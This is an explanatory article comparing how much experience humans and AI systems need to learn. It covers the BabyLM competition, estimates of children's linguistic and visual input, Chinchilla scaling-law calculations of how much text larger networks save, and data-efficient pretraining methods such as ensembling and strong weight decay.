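# Human and AI learning compared: speed, world models, range of action, and whether the gaps can be closed

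## What is being compared, and how

Researchers often compare people with artificial intelligence (AI) systems by asking how much experience each needs to reach a given level of skill. A learner that needs little has high sample efficiency, also called data efficiency. By most counts, AI systems need from a few hundred to about a million times as much experience as people. Writers on the subject usually also claim that people have richer models of cause and effect and can act in the world in more ways.

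The machines in these comparisons are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time. Game-playing programs and robots more often use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward signal such as the score.

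### Three claims

The number game shows, on a small scale, how people can learn from fewer examples than a model needs. A player sees one or more numbers that fit a hidden rule and judges which other numbers fit it too. Someone who sees only 16 might guess that the rule is even numbers, powers of two, or numbers close to 16. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), people's answers were about as close to an ideal statistical reasoner's with one example as with several. A GPT model given one number rarely generalized beyond it and needed more examples to catch up. The model was using in-context learning, which means it adapted to examples within a session without any change to its parameters. The result covers only one game and one model, but it isolates the effect well.

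The claim about causes concerns world models, which are internal models that predict what will happen next, including what follows from an action. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) includes "underlying causal relations" in its definition, and a barometer shows why these relations matter. Its needle falls before rain, so a learner can forecast rain from the needle without knowing anything about air pressure. If somebody pushes the needle down by hand, that learner will expect rain. A learner with a causal world model will not, because such a model still predicts correctly when someone intervenes.

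People seem to pick up models of this kind even from a simple video game. In Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) lists new goals that a person could take up at once, such as getting the lowest possible score, barely beating a friend, or dying as quickly as possible. A network that has learned only which moves raise the score would need retraining for each new goal.

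The technical term for range of action is action space, the set of actions open to an agent at each step. An Atari player has a joystick and a button, while a person in a kitchen has two hands, a voice and the tools in the drawers. *Foom and Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a person who wants to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot and gets rapidly better within a few hours, without anyone having to run a research project first. A machine's action space also depends partly on engineering. A language model on its own can only produce tokens. The software around it, called a harness, gives it tools, memory and a way to act, and engineers can extend the harness without the model learning anything.

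### Four choices behind every ratio

Anyone who puts a number on one of these gaps has to pick a unit. Tokens suit language, miles suit driving, and games allow hours or moves. The choice matters because a unit can leave things uncounted. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, measures human efficiency by the number of actions people took on their first attempt, so a player who studies the screen for ten minutes and then makes one move has used one action. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares a child's words with a model's tokens, but treats its count as illustrative and accurate to within a factor of ten at best, because children's input also includes sights, touch and people who answer back. Counting all of that can shrink the gap a great deal. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, objects that raw sensory data are so repetitive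 that their volume means little, and that deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence despite missing a large part of them.

Learners also differ in their priors, which are what they bring to a task before their first experience of it. Adults bring a lot. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into new skill, and argued that a fair measure must control for both. Otherwise a developer can make a system skilled at any task by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge.

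A recent experiment shows how far the answer can swing. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a small network on 150 billion bytes of synthetic sequences, each from a freshly generated artificial "language", with no human text at all. They then froze its parameters and let it read Wikipedia. At first the network was guessing blindly, at a cost of eight bits per byte. After a million bytes the cost had dropped to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. So did it need a million bytes or 150 billion? Both figures are correct, and they differ by a factor of 150,000. (Predicting the next byte is of course a long way short of speaking English.)

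Comparisons that even out prior experience tend to shrink the gap, but don't always close it. When *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) matched the learning conditions for people and image-recognition networks, the networks needed no more data than people did, but were slower to apply what they had learned to new images. When *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the ARC-AGI-3 games as text, which removes much of the help people get from vision, the human advantage in number of steps did not reappear. The text versions were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial.

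In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) thinks that counting evolution as part of the human past explains little. Patel puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, far too small to hold anything like the terabytes of parameters in a leading model, and suggests that evolution supplied the learning rules and goals while the learning itself still happens within a lifetime. (At two bits per letter of DNA, the genome is under one gigabyte, which strengthens the argument.) Patel's other argument seems harder to answer. If pretraining only makes up for the evolution a model lacks, a pretrained model should learn its next skill about as efficiently as an educated adult. Patel says it doesn't, and points out that a programmer can pick up a new language without a hundred professors.

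A third choice is whether to count practice that happens away from the real task. The deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning program from 2015, played Frostbite for the equivalent of 924 hours, but it also stored its experience and went over each frame about eight more times. Counting those repeats, it had more than 8,000 hours of practice. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program learns a world model and then practises or plans inside it, so it can rehearse a lot from a little real experience. People also rehearse away from the task, but nobody records how long they spend on it.

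Frostbite also shows why skill level matters. The professional player used as the human standard had about two hours of practice, so the usual ratio of machine to human practice is nearly 500 to 1. But the original DQN scored less than 10 per cent of the professional's score, and a ratio between learners at such different levels isn't really a measure of speed. An improved version reached 46 per cent after 231 hours. One of Lake's co-authors reached about 81 per cent in five minutes, after watching two minutes of expert play on video. The improved program had more than 2,700 times as much practice as the co-author and still scored lower.

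### The same learner, counted five ways

In an invented example, a person and a program both learn a new video game in which the player bats back a ball. The person returns nine out of ten balls after one hour. The program reaches the same rate after 10,000 hours, with only 100 spent in the game itself and 9,900 in a simulation it learned from that play. The person had already spent 99 hours on similar games, while the program had no experience with balls. The person makes two moves a second and the program makes twenty.

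| What the count covers | Person | Program | Program's experience relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All practice at this game | 1 hour | 10,000 hours | 10,000 times |
| Real play only | 1 hour | 100 hours | 100 times |
| Real play plus earlier similar games | 100 hours | 100 hours | equal |
| The same, in moves | 720,000 | 7.2 million | 10 times |
| Real play only, up to five balls in ten | 3 minutes | 20 hours | 400 times |

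Each row of the table compares the same two learners but counts different hours of experience. If someone pays for every hour on a real robot, they will care about real play and can ignore the simulated hours. Finding out whether the brain has a better learning method means counting the simulated hours and deciding how much of the person's past to count as well, and there is no clear way to decide that. The table includes 99 hours of similar games, but a seventeen-year-old has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours, and the person is the slower learner if all of them count.

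### Closing a gap and getting round it

Developers have several ways to attack a gap. The most familiar is to build larger models and train them on more data. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data, says roughly what this buys. The usual form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that no amount of either can remove. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. Larger models do need less data for the same error, but the two terms simply add, so a larger N can only shrink one of them. Patel asks what happens if N goes to infinity. For a model that makes the best use of its computing budget, the size term is β/α times the data term. Remove the size term, let the data term grow to fill the space, and the data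 requirement falls by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the exponents from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, 0.34 and 0.28, that comes to between eight and nine, which Patel rounds to ten. Against a gap of thousands or millions it isn't much. The formula describes one way of training, however, and nobody has checked it anywhere near infinite size. It says nothing about what a different algorithm could do.

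In parallel simulation, developers run many copies of a learner in simulated environments at once, which fits years of experience into days. The total across all the copies is the learner's experience-years, which ran to thousands for DeepMind's StarCraft II player AlphaStar. The method saves calendar time but doesn't reduce the amount of experience the learner needs, and it works only where somebody can build a simulator close enough to the real environment.

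Better algorithms could reduce the amount of data AI needs. Ying and colleagues point to evidence that model-based reinforcement learning uses data more efficiently and generalises better than reinforcement learning without a world model. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich use synthetic languages to try to supply a better prior. Another target is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from experience after deployment and retains what it learned.

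The rest is task-specific engineering, which may account for much of the recent progress. Patel describes an industry in which hundreds of human experts per skill write sample answers and marking schemes, including specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files. Enough of this work makes a model competent at the skill, but it doesn't make the model a faster learner, and the next skill will need its own experts.

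A developer closes a gap when the system learns a skill from about as little experience as a person needs, and bypasses it when the system still needs vastly more but the excess no longer matters. This is usually because of amortisation, since one training run serves every copy and every use of the model. If a program needs 10,000 times a person's experience to learn a job, and a million copies then do that job, the experience used per copy is a hundredth of what one person needs. Patel remarks that it would make no sense to train a human programmer who had to read every public repository on GitHub first. A model that learns this slowly can still recover its training cost over billions of sessions.

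Amortisation needs a task that doesn't change and enough data to learn it from. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gives examples where one of these is missing. Few recordings of psychotherapy exist, for privacy reasons, and important negotiations happen in private. In a competitive game, opponents change their tactics, and a slow learner has to catch up again.

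### Where the main writers stand

Patel thinks people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", so larger versions of current models will not match human sample efficiency, though AI companies can still automate a lot of common work without it. Byrnes thinks the brain runs a much better learning algorithm, an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that today's developers are making up for its absence with huge amounts of computing power and labour. Bouchard sees the gap as a reason to think general AI very unlikely in the near term. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists data efficiency as one of six problems that basic research has yet to solve. Byrnes and Bouchard agree that something fundamental is missing but disagree sharply about what follows, because an undiscovered algorithm could be found within a year or in fifty years.

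Knoche (2026) argues in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* that most of the gap comes from unfair comparison. When people learn to drive in thirty hours, for example, they are building on nearly two decades of other learning. Knoche also argues that the ideas still missing from AI are probably not very exotic. Gwern agrees that networks look roughly as efficient as people in like-for-like tests, but finds this puzzling because it doesn't explain why pretraining needs so much data.

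## Children and language models

The best-known ratio of AI training data to human experience is for language. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million words over a seventeen-year-old's roughly 100,000 waking hours. (Patel writes "tokens". At three quarters of a word per token, 200 million words would be about 270 million tokens, which changes the ratio little.) Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has therefore been trained on about 100,000 times as much language as the seventeen-year-old has heard and read, and for 200 trillion tokens the ratio is about a million.

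In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated that a child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, and a child in a quiet home about 100,000. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year. By these estimates, the language models of 2023 had been trained on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children, and at least roughly 1,000 times as much as the best-read adults.

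The largest training set on Frank's list had 3.6 trillion tokens, a figure known only from a leak. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025, on about 40 trillion tokens, or roughly 30 trillion words. The gap between models and people has grown since Frank wrote, because training sets have grown while the amount of language people hear has not.

| Person | Words heard or read | Llama 4 Scout's words for each one |
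|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old in a quiet home | 6 million | 5 million |
| Five-year-old surrounded by talk | 60 million | 500,000 |
| Twenty-year-old from a quiet home, no reading | 30 million | 1 million |
| Twenty-year-old surrounded by talk | 200 million | 150,000 |
| The same, and a keen reader | 400 million | 75,000 |

Children in quiet homes still learn to talk, and Frank notes that they can pick up the rules of a new board game at school. But the ratio compares learners with very different skills. Llama 4 Scout can write software and translate between languages, which no five-year-old can do. A better comparison would be with a model that has read only as much as a child hears.

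### A child's ration of words

A competition called BabyLM has tested every year since 2023 how well language models learn from human amounts of language. Entrants train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words, roughly what a thirteen-year-old has heard, or on 10 million in a smaller track. The organizers give two main reasons for the limit. It might help researchers find methods that also work at larger scale, and a model that learns from as much language as a person hears might help explain how people learn language.

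The organisers provide a corpus, which for the larger track in 2025 had 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles, and smaller amounts of simple Wikipedia articles and adult talk. Entrants can use their own text instead. Since 2025 a model can go through its training text at most ten times, so one in the larger track may process a billion words. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object that a child hears the data only once. Children do remember and replay some of what they hear, but nobody knows how much.

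The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, like "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Other tests check whether a model can track where an object is after several moves, or whether human readers slow down at the words the model gives a low probability.

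According to Wilcox et al. (2025), the first round showed that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet through mechanisms that are plausible in a person.

### What worked at this scale

The biggest gains have come from changing the model's training task or the design of its network. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, was trained simultaneously to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. It scored 81 per cent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million.

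Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, retrained GPT-BERT as a baseline under the new limit of ten passes through the training text. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat it on language tasks. The best entry, a diffusion model that learns to restore text with many words missing, averaged 58.4 against GPT-BERT's 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the winner scored 58.3 against the baseline's 57.3, using a method that kept hiding the words the model found hardest to predict. GPT-BERT's own score rose by less than six points with ten times as much text and a network about four times as large. More computing power didn't reliably help in either track.

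*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system at Zhejiang University, read the literature, ran experiments and designed two models for the 10-million-word track. It rewrote source texts more compactly to fit more material within the word limit. For the second model, it also hid more of the words near a target, because a model doesn't need words further back when the neighbouring ones reveal the answer.

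That model narrowly led the public leaderboard on 8 September, with 42.25 points to the best rival's 41.80. The score averages nine quite different measures. On grammar, the ten models in the comparison scored from 67 to 73 per cent, well below GPT-BERT's 81 in 2024, when entrants could repeat their data without limit. On everyday physical common sense, the ten scored between 36 and 41, and guessing would score 37.5.

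Copying the order in which children encounter language has been less useful. Curriculum learning, in which the model moves from easy to harder material, was again the most popular approach in 2025. Bazin and colleagues report that entrants have sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical depth without consistent gains. Orderings based on how informative the text is for the model have had more effect, but they may have little to do with how children learn.

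The kind of language a model is trained on also seems to matter less than one might expect. When researchers trained one model on 4.3 million words of conversation with children and another on the same amount of Wikipedia, the two got the same BLiMP score. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) found that Wikipedia was better for tasks about meaning, while speech to children improved grammatical judgments in models that learned a single language. Bazin and colleagues take the mixed results as a sign that these models learn differently from children, because input like a child's should help a model that learns like a child. But transcripts leave a lot out. A child may care whether a parent or a television is speaking, and a transcript turns both into the same kind of text.

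### How far the models fall short

The remaining gap between models and people is small on ordinary grammar. GPT-BERT scores 86 per cent, an individual human judge about 90, and the pooled judgments of twenty people 96. Some BabyLM entries match a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on grammar, although Meta trained that model on trillions of tokens. The same entries fall well short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

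Language models have more trouble with rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the main clause's "is" to the front. A learner who moves the first "is" instead gets "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Models trained on conversations with children do not reliably follow the English rule. On a test built around constructions like this, a small GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words got 65 per cent right, where guessing gives 50. It was barely above chance on question formation, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Several studies suggest that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, when they have heard about 50 million words.

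BabyLM models also lack robust in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues explored testing entries with prompts alone but abandoned the idea for this reason. They cite earlier work in which the circuits behind in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. That is at least ten times the language a person encounters by adulthood, and children learn new games from a few examples long before adulthood. This is probably the clearest evidence from BabyLM of a real difference in sample efficiency, because it concerns the ability to learn rather than stored facts.

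A similar gap appears in pragmatics, the part of language that concerns what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In a prize-winning 2025 paper, researchers tested whether models can detect when a reply is irrelevant or gives too little information. Models trained on 100 million words were well behind children.

Some entries also get help from larger models, whose training text isn't included in the word count. A third of the training text for GPT-BERT's winning entry came from Cosmopedia, a collection that a larger language model generated. In 2025 BabyLM ran a separate track in which a pretrained Llama model could correct or grade the student model's writing, and the 2026 rules allow such feedback in the main tracks. The student trains on at most 100 million words, compared with trillions for its teacher. Feedback was worth trying because Frank had suggested that conversation with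 adults might explain part of children's efficiency. But the best interactive entry of 2025 averaged 54.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT reached from text alone.

### What children see and touch

A child who hears the word "cup" is often looking at one. Frank lists this sensory experience as another possible reason for the gap, and if it counts as training data, the child has received more data than the model. The best-known calculation comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who presented it in a 2024 lecture at Harvard. Two million optic-nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second for the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years, deliver about 1.15 million gigabytes. A text corpus of 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each is 20,000 gigabytes, so by this calculation the four-year-old has received 57 times as much data as the model.

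LeCun's figure for the optic nerve is too high. Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas in 2006, and their results imply about 10 bits a second per human fibre, an eighth of what LeCun assumed. The two eyes also see almost the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps 20 per cent. The text corpora used to train language models have grown, but each token carries only about four bits once its predictability is accounted for.

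| | LeCun, to age four | Corrected, to age twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Optic-nerve fibres | 2 million | 1 million, plus 20 per cent for the second eye |
| Rate per fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second |
| Time awake | 58 million seconds | 200 million seconds |
| Visual input | 9.2 × 10^15 bits | 2.4 × 10^15 bits |
| Text corpus | 10 trillion tokens at 16 bits | 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits |
| Text in bits | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^14 |
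| Visual input relative to text | 57 times | 15 times |

Even after the correction, a twelve-year-old has taken in more information than a leading text model. But most of it is repetitive, as Gwern objected. A child sees the same bedroom wall every morning, and the optic nerve transmits it again each time. Patel estimates a person's sensory experience by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean that a model trained on 40 trillion tokens has had between a hundred and a few thousand times as much data as a person. The two estimates of sensory input differ by a factor of thousands because they assume different amounts of it are worth learning from.

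Another approach is to give a model some of a child's sensory input and see what it learns. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy in Australia sometimes wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. A network learned to match video frames with the words that people were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures from the boy's surroundings, it chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. That is impressive for a network trained on about one per cent of his waking hours. But its score fell to about 35 per cent with pictures of objects from elsewhere, whereas a two-year-old has little trouble recognising a cup in somebody else's kitchen.

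Orhan and Lake also trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child's point of view, without any words. On average, the best networks reached about 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. These experiments suggest that current methods can learn a lot from what a child sees, though they haven't yet shown that it speeds up language learning.

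No entry in the BabyLM competition beat the image-and-text baselines in 2024, and the only image-and-text entry in 2025 scored below them. The organisers accept that the ready-made image features they supplied may have limited entrants' results.

### People born blind or deafblind

People born blind are not at a serious disadvantage outside tasks that need sight, which is evidence against the idea that people learn quickly because they take in so much visual data. Gwern and Patel both make this argument about blind and deaf people. Patel adds that deaf people who depend on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, but he gives no count to support this, and a deaf child whose parents sign may see a great deal of language.

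How much data a blind child loses depends on how much information the other senses supply, and estimates of this vary widely. Hearing, touch and the sense of one's own movements might together supply as much information as vision, or less than one per cent of the total. A blind twelve-year-old would still have received about 15 times as much information as the text corpus contains under the first estimate, but only about a seventh as much under the second.

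People born both deaf and blind are a better test, because they lack the two senses that carry the most information. Some have learned language through touch and lead intellectually full lives. There are few of them, though, and the most famous deafblind writer, Helen Keller, could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

A better answer to Patel is that a child who lacks one sense can still learn what it teaches through the others. A blind child can find out by hand that cups hold water, that dropped things fall and that some boxes are too heavy to lift. Frank suggested that such experience ties words to things, and it could do that through any of several senses. A model trained only on text has none of these senses and must work out what "heavy" means from the words used around it. The blindness argument is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people are clever because of the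 number of bits they receive, but it doesn't rule out that a small amount of direct experience teaches as much as a very large amount of text. Many leading models now train on images and video as well, so a comparison that counts what the child sees must also count this data.

### What evolution could have supplied

Human learning might also look fast because evolution had already done the slow part of it. Patel replied that the genome is too small for this explanation to work, and the sizes support that. The genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel puts a leading model at about 5 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up nearly 7,000 times as much space. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, or about 17,000 for each bit of DNA, and the same DNA has to build the rest of the body. Only one or two per cent of the genome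 codes for proteins, but it would be wrong to count only that part, because much of the control over genes lies in the rest.

The genome therefore can't contain a list of trained connection strengths. It could still contain rules that greatly reduce the data needed for learning, because useful rules can be very short. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich used artificial languages to prepare a network for real text. The program that generated those languages takes up far less space than the 150 billion bytes it produced.

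Linguists have argued since the 1960s about whether children are born with rules of grammar. The sentences a child hears are consistent with countless possible grammars, yet children settle on the same one. Noam Chomsky concluded that they are born with limits on what a grammar can be, which he called Universal Grammar. Some researchers think language models have refuted this, since they learn grammar without such limits built in. Bazin and colleagues reply that the models need far more text than a child hears, and that models trained on only a child's amount do badly on the constructions in dispute. They add that this doesn't prove Chomsky right, because it shows only what current models can't do.

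The help children inherit might not be specific to language. By seven months, infants who have heard syllables in an ABA pattern can recognise the pattern in syllables they have never heard. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) built a network with separate channels for what a word is and how it relates to other words. After training on 10 million words, it did better at grammar than a matched standard network, especially at agreement between subject and verb. The change to the architecture helped more than their change to the training task. Their best model in the 100-million-word track ranked sixth out of 55 when they wrote, so a general preference for relations improves efficiency somewhat, but by far less than a factor of a thousand.

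Frank mentions a richer inheritance, in which infants start with basic knowledge of objects, agents and events. Patel favours inherited learning rules and goals, because pretrained models still learn new skills slowly, and cites the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who thinks the goals were evolution's more important discovery. These goals, or loss functions, are the measures of success that the brain learns to improve. A language model usually starts with one loss function, which measures how well it predicts the next token. A baby might have many, covering hunger, pain, novelty and other people's attention. A baby that enjoys faces and voices will spend its time near good examples of language. No BabyLM result tests this idea directly, because a model that reads a fixed corpus can't choose what it learns from.

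## Learning more from a fixed amount of text

AI developers are also starting to run short of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite estimates that the text on the web grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers can try to get more out of the text they have by making the network larger or using more computing power on each page.

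### What a larger network saves

The Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, can be used to estimate how much training text a larger network saves. L is the error (usually called the loss), A/N^α is the size term, and B/D^β is the data term.

DeepMind researchers fitted the five constants in 2022, using more than 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. They refitted the constants to 240 data points read off one of the original charts and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

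Patel's argument that even unlimited size saves little text depends on the ratio between the size term, A/N^α, and the data term, B/D^β, in the formula for loss. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the amount of data, D. So in a model that makes the best use of its compute, one per cent more parameters must lower the loss by as much as one per cent more data. This means αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the size term is β/α times the data term. A model of unlimited size could therefore reach the same loss with text reduced by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is 8.5 with the original constants (α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849 before rounding) and 7.1 with the corrected ones.

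The law is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows how much text larger networks would need to reach the same loss, calculated with the corrected constants.

| Parameters | Size term | Data term | Tokens needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.4 trillion | none |
| 700 billion | 0.037 | 0.120 | 390 billion | 3.6 times |
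| 7 trillion | 0.016 | 0.140 | 255 billion | 5.5 times |
| 150 trillion | 0.006 | 0.151 | 208 billion | 6.7 times |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.157 | 188 billion | 7.4 times |

The last figure is slightly above 7.1 because Chinchilla was a little smaller than the corrected law recommends. The first tenfold increase in size achieves roughly half of the possible saving. Even a network of unlimited size would need about 700 times the 270 million tokens of language that Patel estimates a seventeen-year-old has encountered.

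### Where the formula could be wrong

The training runs behind the law used models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens of text. The calculation extends the law far outside both ranges, to a person's 270 million tokens and an infinite network. The models were all transformers, the standard design for language models, and the law assumes that each piece of text is new to the model. The calculation therefore sets a limit only for transformers trained on text they have not seen before.

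*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the law's recommended split of a computing budget between model size and data holds up well. The law is less well established at extreme ratios of data to model size. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the losses were strangely high, up to 70 per cent above those of models with similar computing budgets. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, below 0.4, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. A brain with 150 trillion synapses and 270 million tokens of language would have about 0.000002 tokens per synapse. So the runs closest to the brain's ratio did worse than the law predicts, although nobody knows why.

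The law also treats size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they interact, since raising both together lowers the loss by more than the law allows. They put the two terms inside a bracket and raise the sum to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On their two main sets of training runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, compared with 1 in the Chinchilla law. Patel's calculation still applies, because the best split between size and data obeys the same condition as before. With the exponents from their various fits, it gives savings of between 2.6 and 14 times. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar interaction when models go over a small text many times. Extra text helped larger models more, so extra size helped less when text was scarce.

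The choice of starting model makes a bigger difference. Companies often train small models on far more text than is optimal under the law, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, like the smallest Llama 3.1, nearly all the avoidable loss comes from its small size. By the corrected formula, a network of unlimited size could match it with about 90 billion tokens, or 166 times less text. So a good part of the gap between models like this and people comes from the decision to save money on running them. But 90 billion tokens is still more than 300 times what a person gets.

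All these savings hold at equal loss, but people and models don't have equal loss. Knoche notes that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2022. People hold conversations and solve problems without ever becoming that good at prediction. Patel compares a saving of about a factor of ten at equal loss with a gap of a factor of thousands or millions between learners that are good at different things. The conclusion that people are on another scaling curve therefore doesn't strictly follow, though it may still be right, since nobody has explained how people become so capable with so little text.

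### Synapses and parameters

Knoche thinks the brain's size partly explains how it learns from so little data. A lifetime limits how much a person can experience, while extra synapses require only more energy, so evolution would have favoured a very large network trained on very little data. Knoche counts about 150 trillion synapses and compares them with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, one of the largest models. Patel's figures are 100 trillion and 5 trillion.

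By the corrected Chinchilla formula, neither ratio explains much of the gap. If a 10-trillion-parameter model is trained on the best amount of data for its size, making it fifteen times larger reduces the data it needs by a factor of about four. Knoche does not claim that size explains the whole gap, and also describes the brain as running a learning procedure tuned for large networks and scarce data. If so, the constants from transformer training may not apply to the brain, but the learning procedure would then explain much of the gap, which is close to what Patel and Byrnes believe.

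Setting one synapse equal to one parameter assumes that each holds about the same amount of useful learning. Beniaguev et al. (2021), whom Knoche cites, found that imitating a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers. That could mean a synapse is worth many parameters. But nobody tested how many neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network. Much of a neuron's complicated behaviour may also do nothing useful. Byrnes compares a neuron to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe physically but works as an on/off switch.

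Other differences suggest that a synapse is equivalent to less than one parameter. An image network can use one edge detector across the whole picture, while the visual cortex needs a separate copy for each part of the visual field. Knoche treats one synapse per parameter as a probably conservative baseline and accepts that the true figure is unclear. In a reply to Knoche's post, Byrnes concedes that the idea of the brain as an enormous language model "hangs together" but rejects it, partly because brains keep learning throughout life and because cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers.

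### Spending computing power to save text

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, somewhat less than Patel's estimate for a person, with no limit on computing power. They first repeated the text and enlarged the network, as developers usually do when text runs short. Beyond a certain point, both changes made the models fit the training text too closely and predict new text less well. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss this recipe could reach was 3.75.

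They then used much stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this setting, the loss kept falling as the networks grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at a projected loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large network. They also trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. With infinitely many networks of infinite size, the projected loss was 3.17.

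Kim and colleagues estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the lower loss. That estimate relies on extrapolating fitted curves twice, to an infinite number of networks and to networks of infinite size. The best ensemble they trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The projected saving stayed above fivefold in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves suggest that it would persist with more, but they did not test it on the trillions of tokens that leading models use.

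The experiment also bears on the argument about brain size. With strong weight decay, performance improved much faster with network size than in the Chinchilla law, with an exponent of 1.02 instead of 0.34. This held for networks up to 140 times larger, relative to the amount of training text, than Chinchilla's rule recommends. The right training method evidently helps large networks learn from little text. But even an infinitely large single network would only match the standard recipe trained on 2.29 times as much data, and ensembles of smaller networks did better.

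An ensemble takes more computation to run than one model because every member has to process every prompt. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had eight networks generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter network on that text and the original. The single network kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement and took no more computation to run than any one of the eight.

Kim and colleagues saved much more data when they continued training Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the standard settings. They estimated a 17.5-fold saving in data.

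This comparison slightly overstates the ensemble's advantage. The 73-billion-token run used neither an ensemble nor settings chosen for scarce data, and smaller batches alone raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5. Still, the result bears on Patel's claim that pretrained models are slow to learn their next skill. At least some of that slowness seems to come from how developers use the data, because the same starting model learned as much from a fraction of it.

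### The best result so far

The largest gain in data efficiency yet for training from scratch appears to come from Slowrun, a challenge that fixes the text at 100 million tokens and leaves computing power almost unlimited. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reached 12.9 times the data efficiency of the challenge's baseline on prediction and 16 times on the average of three question-answering tests. Their networks had 1.8 billion parameters and went over the text 960 times in total.

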